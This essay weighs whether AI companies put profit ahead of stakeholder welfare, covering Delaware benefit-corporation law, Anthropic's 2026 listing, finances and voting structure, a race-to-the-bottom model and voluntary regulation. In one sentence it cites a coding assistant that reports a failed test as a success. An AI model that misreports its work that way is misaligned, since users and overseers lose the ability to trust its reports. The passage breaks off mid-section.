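# Profit and stakeholder welfare in AI companies: whether they conflict, and how companies decide

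## AI companies, their stakeholders and what company law requires

The companies that build the most capable AI systems sell subscriptions and access to their models, and they raise very large sums from investors who expect a return. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have also written a commitment to humanity into their founding documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the "long-term benefit of humanity".

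People have long debated whether a company can serve its investors and everyone else at once, and which side gives way when it cannot. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the modern debate to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued opposing sides in the *Harvard Law Review*.

### Who has a stake

A stakeholder is anyone a company's decisions affect. For an AI company, that means its employees, the people and businesses that use its models, and the public, including people who have never used a chatbot but could lose a job to one or be defrauded by someone using one. Economists use the term externality for a cost like these, which falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts. Unhappy customers and employees can end their contracts with the company, but people who bear an externality have no contract to end, which makes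 public safety a harder case than customer service.

It is unclear who counts as a stakeholder. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) reviewed the 32 US state statutes that allow directors to consider stakeholders. Employees and customers appear in 31 of them, local communities in 22, society in general in 13 and the environment in two, while 14 end with a catch-all phrase. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that advocates of stakeholder governance mostly let directors decide such matters as whether to count the employees of a rival the company is about to outcompete, people in distant countries or future customers. Anthropic's stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, is about as broad as possible because it includes people not yet born. The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) found that the company's earliest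 document, from 2021, used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

### What "profit" means at a company that spends more than it earns

Whether Anthropic made money in the first half of 2026 depends on the measure used. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. The enormous net loss was an accounting effect, because the company had to revalue notes tied to its stock after the stock rose.

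The third-quarter results are just as hard to interpret. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Rijo reports that Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

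A company in this position gives up earnings now to earn more later, so this year's profit is a poor guide to what it does for its shareholders. Profit maximisation is better understood as choosing whatever gives shareholders the most value over the long run, which for a loss-making company includes pursuing growth and market share. A loss, even of billions in a quarter, is therefore not evidence that the company is putting other interests ahead of its shareholders'.

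### Three meanings of "must"

A trade-off is a choice in which a stakeholder gains only if shareholders give something up. People who say that AI companies "must" trade safety or welfare against profit may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

One claim is that directors have a legal duty to put profit first. If that were true, the remedy would be a new statute or a different kind of company, and the directors' good intentions would hardly matter.

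Another argument is that a company that tests its models for longer, or turns away lucrative but harmful business, loses customers, capital and staff to less scrupulous rivals, whatever its charter permits. How far this holds depends on the company's slack, meaning the profit it can forgo without losing its funding or market position, or its leaders losing control. A company with a lot of slack is under little pressure to act as its rivals do. A company with none would be helped by a rule that binds all its rivals, but not by a nobler charter. Mowshowitz sees this pressure in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

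The remaining claim, that a company cannot maximise two different goals at once, is hard to deny. Bebchuk and Tallarita give the example of a profitable company that already pays enough to attract and keep good staff. It could still raise wages by cutting dividends, which would leave the staff somewhat better off and the shareholders somewhat worse off. Choices like this remain even after a company has adopted every generous policy that pays for itself. But the claim does not establish which goal should take priority, or whether helping other stakeholders would cost a thousandth of profits or half of them. Concluding that profit must take priority requires a further argument, from law, competition or ethics.

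### Friedman and Freeman

The best-known ethical argument for profit is *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), published in the *New York Times Magazine*. Friedman argues that a corporate executive works for the owners of the business and must run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies is spending other people's money. The stockholders pay if returns fall, the customers if prices rise, and the employees if wages drop. Friedman considers this taxation by someone who wasn't elected, has no particular expertise in social problems, and may well be dismissed by the stockholders. The argument has two weaknesses when applied to AI companies. First, Friedman accepted that owners may want something other than money, as the founders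 of a hospital do, and that their manager should then serve that aim. Investors who buy into a company with a public mission on the cover of its prospectus resemble such owners at least a little. Second, Friedman left harms such as pollution to legislators, so his doctrine protects the public only as well as the existing rules do. Because AI develops faster than legislation, an executive could follow the doctrine fully and still leave considerable harm unchecked.

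R. Edward Freeman, a business scholar at the University of Virginia, set out the main rival view in a 1984 book, *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. *Stakeholder Theory*, a short account from Freeman's school, the Darden School of Business, describes it as a view of capitalism that stresses the ties between a business and its customers, suppliers, employees, investors and communities. The theory rejects the idea that business decisions and moral decisions are separate. In *Managing for Stakeholders*, Freeman regards the opposition between stakeholders and shareholders as a distraction. In his later writing, the central idea is that stakeholders' interests are joint, meaning that a firm creates value for all the groups together. When their interests seem to conflict, the manager's job is to look for a way of doing business that serves both sides. Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in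 *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"*, objected that Freeman and his allies criticise shareholder value without offering an alternative theory that evidence could support. The claim that interests are joint looks most plausible for groups that can withhold something the firm needs, such as skilled engineers or large customers, and least plausible for people who have no dealings with the firm but are harmed by its activities.

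### Instrumental and pluralistic policies

A company that treats its stakeholders well may have either of two policies, which can look identical from outside. Under an instrumental stakeholder policy, it treats them well because, and only as far as, doing so raises shareholder value. Under a pluralistic stakeholder policy, it treats their welfare as an end in itself and weighs it against shareholder value.

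Bebchuk and Tallarita, who drew this distinction, argue that the instrumental policy is no different from ordinary shareholder value, since both recommend treating stakeholders well only when it is profitable in the long run. Friedman accepted this policy too, and gave the example of a large employer in a small town that spends money on local amenities because they make recruitment easier. Suppose an AI company is considering a safeguard against misuse of its model. If the safeguard will prevent a scandal that would cost more than the safeguard does, a company with either policy will pay for it. If the people it protects are strangers who would never trace the harm back to the company, only the pluralistic policy gives a reason to pay. Public statements seldom reveal which policy a company has, a complaint Bebchuk and Tallarita make about the 2019 pledge to "all stakeholders" by the Business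 Roundtable, an association of US chief executives.

The pluralistic policy is also hard to apply, because its supporters have not produced a method for weighing one group's gain against another's loss, or for putting a figure on things like an employee's peace of mind. Bebchuk and Tallarita do not think this refutes the policy, but they argue that its results then depend entirely on how directors use their discretion, which is broad under US law.

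### Directors' duties in Delaware

American company law is state law, and Delaware's matters most, since 61% of the companies in the S&P 1500 share index were incorporated there at the end of 2020. Directors of Delaware companies owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty because they manage other people's property. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the traditional position that directors of ordinary corporations have a duty to maximise stockholder value.

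Courts hardly enforce directors' duty to serve shareholders' interests in everyday decisions, because under the business judgment rule they do not second-guess decisions made in good faith. Directors can justify nearly any act of generosity as an investment in reputation, recruitment or political goodwill. If an AI company's board holds back a model for two more months of testing, it can say that an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay, and a judge will not redo the calculation. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that corporate leaders face no significant practical risk of failing to justify such a decision in court.

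This largely refutes the claim that the law compels AI companies to put profit first, even for those with the ordinary corporate form. But the rule that protects a board when it delays a release also protects it when it decides that two more months of testing are not worth the money. If directors regularly choose profit anyway, the reason must be their pay, their prospects of re-election, their competitors or their beliefs.

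### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that has stockholders and can pay dividends. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not rank these interests. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

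A PBC's directors can therefore give up profit for the mission without having to present doing so as a long-term investment. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock.

Customers, employees and members of the public cannot sue to make directors give up profit. Under the statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and directors owe no duty to anyone else on account of the public benefit. The stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) gave for its May funding round, 2% of the company was worth roughly $19 billion. Since Anthropic listed, stockholders have needed only $2 million of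 shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price.

Winning a suit over the duty to balance is harder than getting it into court. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict who fails to strike the balance has not, for the purposes of personal liability, acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the company can shield its directors from damages. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have yet to define what the balance requires, and expects PBCs to benefit from the form's good reputation while continuing to put shareholders first.

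Latsonas also thinks that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue a PBC that strayed from its purpose. That is doubtful for suits over how a PBC balances its interests, because the statute allows only stockholders to bring them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California won concessions from OpenAI when it reorganised in 2025, but their leverage came from the charitable mission of the nonprofit that controlled it.

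### Legal forms in December 2026

The status is also easy to give up. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year. It is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised a then-record $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

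Anthropic broke that record in November and remained a PBC. It sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the shares opened at $111.50, which put the company on course for a valuation of $2 trillion. The new stockholders have less say than they would in most companies, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board.

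| Company | Legal form | Ownership and control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google and Google DeepMind) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Listed | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta (owner of Facebook and Instagram) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Listed | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC since October 2025 | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors; Microsoft held about 27% after the reorganisation | Latsonas |
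| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Listed since 19 November 2026; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors | Anthropic |
| xAI | For-profit; benefit corporation only from April 2023 to May 2024 | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Future of Life Institute; CBS News |

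## The view that profit comes first whenever the two conflict

Delaware law leaves directors almost free to put safety ahead of earnings, so people who think profit comes first in every conflict attribute this to pressure from customers, investors and rivals rather than to the law. They think this pressure is much the same whatever a company's charter says and whoever runs it.

### Who predicts this outcome and who welcomes it

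In January 2024, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argued that companies usually supply what their customers want, because a company that doesn't will lose business to one that does. Laws constrain companies further. Barnett observed that customer demand and law were already shaping commercial systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and he saw no strong reason to expect this to change as AI became more general. He disputed the idea that the first team to build a general AI will decide what the AI values. If AI instead arrives as a long series of commercial products, the character of a leader such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matters much less than market structure and regulation.

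This is a more modest claim than "profit always wins", and it applies better to some stakeholders than to others. Customers have strong reason to avoid a coding assistant that deletes their files, but little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help someone rob a stranger. For harms to outsiders, Barnett's argument therefore depends almost entirely on regulation.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects AI companies' need for capital to defeat even creative governance. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, who returned within a week. A company can design whatever board it likes, but it still needs enormous sums from investors who want a return. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023)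 quotes the conclusion that creative governance structures may help for a while but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks.

The bluntest statement of this view is the 2026 Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies*, which says that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time". The columnist does not doubt that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sincerely wants to steer AI away from bad outcomes, but thinks his sincerity makes no difference to how the conflict is resolved.

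Only the Financial Times columnist also welcomes the outcome, arguing that corporate capitalism is meant to work this way, that it has made people free and prosperous, and that profit and the common good coincide in most cases. But the columnist adds that corporations pay for the externalities they create only when forced to, and asks for regulation matched to specific harms and for stronger liability. The columnist's approval is therefore conditional, much as Friedman's was, and depends on legislators passing such rules. Tallarita makes nearly the same forecast but treats it as a warning. Evidence that companies give way to commercial pressure would support both forecasts, but whether the outcome is good depends on the quality of the rules.

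### From the need for capital to the loss of influence

The argument has four steps, and they are not equally secure.

The argument for this view starts from a premise that nobody seriously disputes, which is that training frontier models costs more than a company can raise from donations or early sales. OpenAI is the standard example. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that OpenAI started as a nonprofit, failed to raise enough from donors, and set up a for-profit arm in which investors could earn a capped return. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

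Investors expect their money back with a profit, and they know that the company will soon ask for more. The Financial Times columnist infers that they will push aside executives who are too cautious. This inference is less certain, because investors in technology companies often wait years for a return, and some may think caution protects their money. It also assumes that investors can remove an executive, which depends on who holds the votes.

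The third step is that a company that gives up revenue falls behind. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, law professors at the University of Minnesota, argue that for-profit rivals can raise more money by promising investors higher returns, and can hire away engineers with higher pay or the chance to build bigger systems sooner. They suggest that even engineers who worry about AI risk want to work where the most advanced research happens.

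Finally, a careful company that has fallen behind no longer influences how the technology develops. One laboratory's slowing down does not help the public if the others continue at full speed, because a catastrophe at any of them would affect everyone. McDonnell and Rozenshtein call AI safety "one giant negative externality" for this reason. This argument is strongest for the most extreme risks. For lesser risks, a careful company's own customers still benefit from its care, even if it has only a tenth of the market.

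If cautious companies fall behind, the ones left at the front will look like profit maximisers even if nobody at them set out to maximise profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call it "amoral drift" when market pressure gradually destroys a company's social mission. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the term to OpenAI, where Altman got his job back because of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier of computing power, and a workforce that the company could not replace. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to side with investors.

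The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence than people often think. The board publicly complained that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and did not say that it was stopping an unsafe product. The aftermath shows that investors and staff can reverse a board's decision within days, but not whether they would have fought as hard over a two-month delay to a model.

### A mathematical model of the race

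In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small model of the competitive part of the argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

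A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams make their choice without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, and that all of them start from the same safety level. One team considers trimming its safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it expects to gain *d* × *e* × *s*/*μ*. Against that, it wins one race in *n*, and its AI would then be less safe by *d*, so it expects to lose *d*/*n*. The teams have no reason to trim further once gain and loss are equal, which happens at

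*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* set to 1, the results are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Surprisingly, information also makes the race more dangerous. If all the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is complete, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because the runner-up will drop every precaution to catch up. With two teams and *μ* = 1, that lead averages a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. AI companies publish test scores with most new models, which puts them closer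 to this case than to the one in the table.

The teams in the model care about avoiding disaster as much as anyone, since it would leave them with nothing, but they still cut safety. Enmity need not come from money either. A team has high enmity for public-spirited reasons if it distrusts its rivals and believes that its own victory would serve safety.

The model can't be used to measure how much a company loses by being cautious, because it assumes the answer. It assumes that safety and speed trade off one for one, that the race has a single finishing line, and that there are no customers or courts. Real AI companies have released many AI systems in succession, and a company that came second in the spring may lead by the autumn. The model is good evidence that a race could lead sensible teams to take terrible risks, but it gives no reason to think that a particular safeguard would make a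 particular company lose its place.

### When competing companies invest in safety anyway

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies in most industries make reasonably safe products without anyone appealing to their consciences. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for the injuries they cause, and regulators punish companies that break the rules, so caution is profitable where these pressures work.

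Market pressure, liability and regulation work only under certain conditions. Customers must be able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and must care about the difference. Courts must be able to trace an injury to the product's maker, who must have enough money to pay. Regulators must understand the technology well enough to write a sensible rule. Most of these conditions hold when a chatbot gives a user false tax advice, but hardly any hold when a model helps a stranger design a pathogen. The damage from a pathogen could also exceed the value of the company, so even strict liability would leave part of the risk with the public.

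For risks of this second sort, Askell and colleagues expect competition to produce too little safety, which they treat as a collective action problem, though not a hopeless one. A company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too, and if everybody gains a lot from shared caution. It is also more likely to be careful if it would lose little by being the only careful company, gain little by taking advantage of a careful rival, and suffer badly in a race without precautions. All of these conditions can change. For example, outside inspection builds trust, and joint research on safety reduces what a company loses by being careful alone.

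Their analysis makes "profit wins every time" look too strong as a general law, since in many cases profit and stakeholder welfare don't conflict. Pessimists can still make a narrower claim about harms to outsiders, which customers cannot see and courts cannot put a price on. For those harms, much depends on what it costs a company to be careful when its competitors are not.

### How much slack Anthropic has

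If no AI company had room to give up profit, leaders' intentions would not affect what their companies do. Anthropic is the best company on which to test whether companies have that room, because it professes the most concern about safety and has had to publish its finances.

Anthropic has financial slack, contrary to the claim that there is none. According to Parekh's account of the prospectus, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that outside banking only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more. In November Anthropic added $81.3 billion from its public offering and, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), $26 billion from a private placement. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company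 expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. That is more than the two sums combined, possibly because it includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

The June balance and the November proceeds total nearly $250 billion. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so at that rate it could have operated for more than three years without revenue. A safety delay that cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue would use up less than 1% of the money.

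The sale also counts against one step of the argument from capital. In 2024 McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected ordinary for-profit companies to be better at raising money than companies with unusual controls. Two years later a company whose trustees elect most of its board made the largest share sale in history. Investors bought the shares despite the controls, though perhaps because they doubt that the controls will ever cost them much.

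Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in contracts and leases, of which $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or rights of termination, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company's cash would cover a little over a third of the remaining $680 billion or so. Some payments run to 2045, but much of the money is due early. Parekh lists $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's AI chips, supplied through the chipmaker Broadcom. Spread evenly, these leases alone would cost $32 billion a year, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

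Williams concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup what it has promised to spend. It will pay easily if sales keep growing exponentially, but it could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to its limit. Anthropic can therefore afford a few costly decisions, but not years of slow growth. It chose to make these commitments, and contracts that a company cannot cancel reduce its financial slack and make some cautious options very expensive for its later leaders.

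Anthropic's improving business eases the financial pressure on it somewhat. According to Parekh's figures, the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Even so, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to burn billions of dollars and ask investors for patience in its first years on the stock market.

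### Who could punish Anthropic for being careful

Investors who lose patience usually vote against the directors or threaten to. At Anthropic they would lose that vote, because a single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the general vote (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The share carries no right to profits. New stock cannot dilute it, and public shareholders divide the other 49.9% however many shares they buy (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The founders' vote decides the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not elect.

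Under this structure, investors have no vote that could remove Amodei, although the Financial Times columnist wrote that they would sack him for striking the wrong balance between safety and competition. This protection depends on the founders staying together. If most of them cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's, and the protection lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

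Buyers did not demand a discount for this lack of control in the past either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison suggests that investors will give up control when they want the shares badly enough. It does not show that weak shareholders make companies prosper, since a company with excellent prospects can more easily insist on such terms.

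Shareholders can still sell their shares. Tallarita told NPR that a safety decision that hurts the business will move the share price and give investors reason to press the company. After jumping on the first day, Anthropic's shares fell back almost to the offer price on the second before closing at $88.91. Zinner points out that those trades were between investors and took no money from the company. But a low price would hurt Anthropic later, when it wanted to raise more capital or recruit with shares.

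The founders' votes don't protect them from suppliers. In 2023 Microsoft's hold over OpenAI came from its computing power and its willingness to hire the staff, and no special share would have blocked either. Anthropic's suppliers now have a similar mix of roles. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies equipment and offers to finance part of the rent, bought about $1 billion of stock the day after trading began. Google put in about $10 billion, and in exchange Anthropic could ask it for only $10 billion in further financing, down from $20 billion. A supplier with a long contract wants the customer to keep growing, but it also has nearly as much to lose as the customer if the relationship ends, so each has leverage over the other.

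### Falling behind rivals

The pessimists' strongest argument is about market position. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a few months when Anthropic's models were somewhat weaker and OpenAI gained ground. If he is right, a voluntary delay of the same length could also slow growth.

Mowshowitz also finds in the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is the most telling evidence for the view that profit comes first, because many safety researchers regard self-improving AI as the development that most calls for caution, yet Anthropic tells investors it cannot do without it. In the amended prospectus, which Rijo examined, Anthropic warns that it may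 "imminently" reach its own safety policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as it took to be confident in their safety, and would not yield to business or political pressure, NPR reports. That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. They could both be true if "pacing" means briefly delaying a particular model rather than slowing the race between companies. The company's cash and votes can protect a short delay most easily.

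Barnett conceded that a handful of companies may dominate AI, because training and running it is so much cheaper per user at large scale, and that competitors would then find it hard to unseat them. Their leaders might also become rich and powerful enough to matter politically. Both developments would give leaders' values more weight than the customer argument allows, though Barnett did not think they would make those values the main influence. The concession seems more significant now than it did in January 2024, since a newcomer would need sums like Anthropic's $250 billion to threaten the leaders. In the race model, fewer teams also means more safety. But concentration protects the leading companies only from newcomers, and an established rival took business from Anthropic in the summer.

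So the claim that AI companies have no slack is wrong about the company that publishes its accounts, at least on money and votes. OpenAI and the others may be in a different position. The claim is much closer to true of the overall pace of development, which no single company controls. NPR reports that Altman described the rivalry to an audience in New York as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called that a bad thing.

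### Rules that bind every rival

If caution puts a company behind its rivals, a rule that applies to all of them reduces that disadvantage. In the race model, no team would lose its place by meeting a minimum safety level that applied to every team. This is why most people who predict that profit will come first call for regulation, and why some companies say they want it too.

The companies could write the rule themselves, but competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing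 to give customers less, and subscribers get less if better models arrive more slowly. The suit sets customers' interests against those of the wider public, a conflict that people who argue that markets give people what they want tend to overlook.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman, according to the Associated Press, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The disagreement is partly about what the companies would be discussing. An agreement not to release models before a set date would restrict the companies' output, while sharing a method for testing models would not. Only the first kind of agreement would relieve the pressure of the race. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts whom a business group consulted opposed a formal exemption but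 favoured guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it safer to cooperate on testing but would probably do less for a joint slowdown.

Governments can require what companies may not agree to among themselves. The Financial Times columnist would rely mainly on liability, as with explosives and other useful but dangerous products, so that investors lose money when safety fails. Companies would still seek profit, but liability would change what is profitable. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would instead have governments favour companies with stronger internal controls, through lighter regulation or a preference in government contracts. In the most extreme version of their proposal, only companies with an approved structure could develop AI. They caution that a company could move to another country, and that regulators might trust the approved structures so much that they stopped monitoring the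 companies.

The United States has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. Under the first deadlines, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

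The accord covers the main American rivals at the same time, so none of them falls behind another by hiring an auditor. Auditors could also create some of the trust that Askell and colleagues thought cooperation needed, if companies come to believe what the auditors report about their competitors. But these commitments do not limit how fast anyone trains or releases a model, they do not cover developers in China, and a company that finds them too expensive can withdraw.

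## The view that safety and good treatment pay for themselves

Voluntary commitments like those in the White House accord would be enough if caution were good business, because companies would keep them for their own benefit. Some people think caution mostly is good business. They accept that a safeguard or a pay rise costs money this year, but they expect the company to recover the money because customers trust it, staff stay and regulators leave it alone. If they are right, an instrumental stakeholder policy would lead a company to do nearly everything a pluralistic one would, and it would hardly matter which its leaders believed in.

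This view is close to Freeman's idea that stakeholders' interests are joint, but is easier to test because it implies that companies that behave well should make more money in the long run.

### How good conduct could raise an AI company's profits

The most direct gain is the trust of business customers. Companies increasingly use AI agents, models that take actions such as writing code or operating a computer. An agent with access to a bank's systems can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says that a safety failure could cost Anthropic money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust. Rolfes adds that the chipmaker Nvidia can afford to offer powerful models cheaply to sell more chips. Anthropic would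 then have to compete on its products, customer relationships and how far people trust its models.

These are an analyst's expectations, not measurements. Rolfes also wants Anthropic to become so embedded in its customers' business that switching would be almost impossible, but then customers could hardly punish a lapse in safety by leaving. Trust may therefore matter most while a company is still winning its customers. Rolfes advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

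A model can also sell better because it is better aligned, meaning it does what its developer and users intend. A coding assistant that reports a failed test as a success has a small alignment problem and is a bad product. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on competition over safety, describes how upset customers press companies to fix unreliable models. Its example is a chief executive who promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive that day. OpenAI and Anthropic both had problems with unreliable models at the time, and once one found a fix, competition would push the other to find one too.

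Profit and safety conflict least here, because the same research makes the model safer and easier to sell. But this is true only for faults that paying users notice and dislike. Someone who wants help committing fraud sees a refusal as a defect, and even legitimate customers may want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Preventing injuries also saves a company from lawsuits. Families of young people who died by suicide have already sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters. A company that expects to pay damages for such deaths has a financial reason to prevent them, and that reason gets stronger as courts become more willing to hold developers responsible.

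A good safety record may persuade legislators to regulate lightly. If they do set a new standard, a company that already meets it has an advantage over rivals that have to catch up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the principles behind voluntary safety policies, including the company's own, helped inform early rules in California, New York and the European Union. However, Rolfes doesn't regard regulation as much of a hurdle for Anthropic, which suggests that avoiding it is not worth much to the company.

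Light regulation also benefits the whole industry, so a careful company gets only part of the benefit of the goodwill it creates. An accident at a careless rival can lead to strict rules for every company. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that companies' promises to look after stakeholders also raise false hopes and so delay laws that would protect people better. When that happens, the company profits from its good conduct while the public goes without that protection.

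Finally, a careful company may find it easier to hire. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, guesses that fewer than 100 people are skilled enough to lead research towards superintelligence, and thinks many of them won't choose an employer on pay alone. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought that even worried engineers want to work where the most advanced research happens. Both could be right if researchers want an employer that is careful and also in the lead. In that case, caution helps a company recruit only until it makes the company lose its lead.

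### Whether a careful leader pulls its rivals up

Anthropic has popularised the phrase "race to the top" for its hope that a leading company can make safety a selling point, so that its rivals have to match it. If this worked, the careful company would not fall behind, because its competitors would soon bear the same costs.

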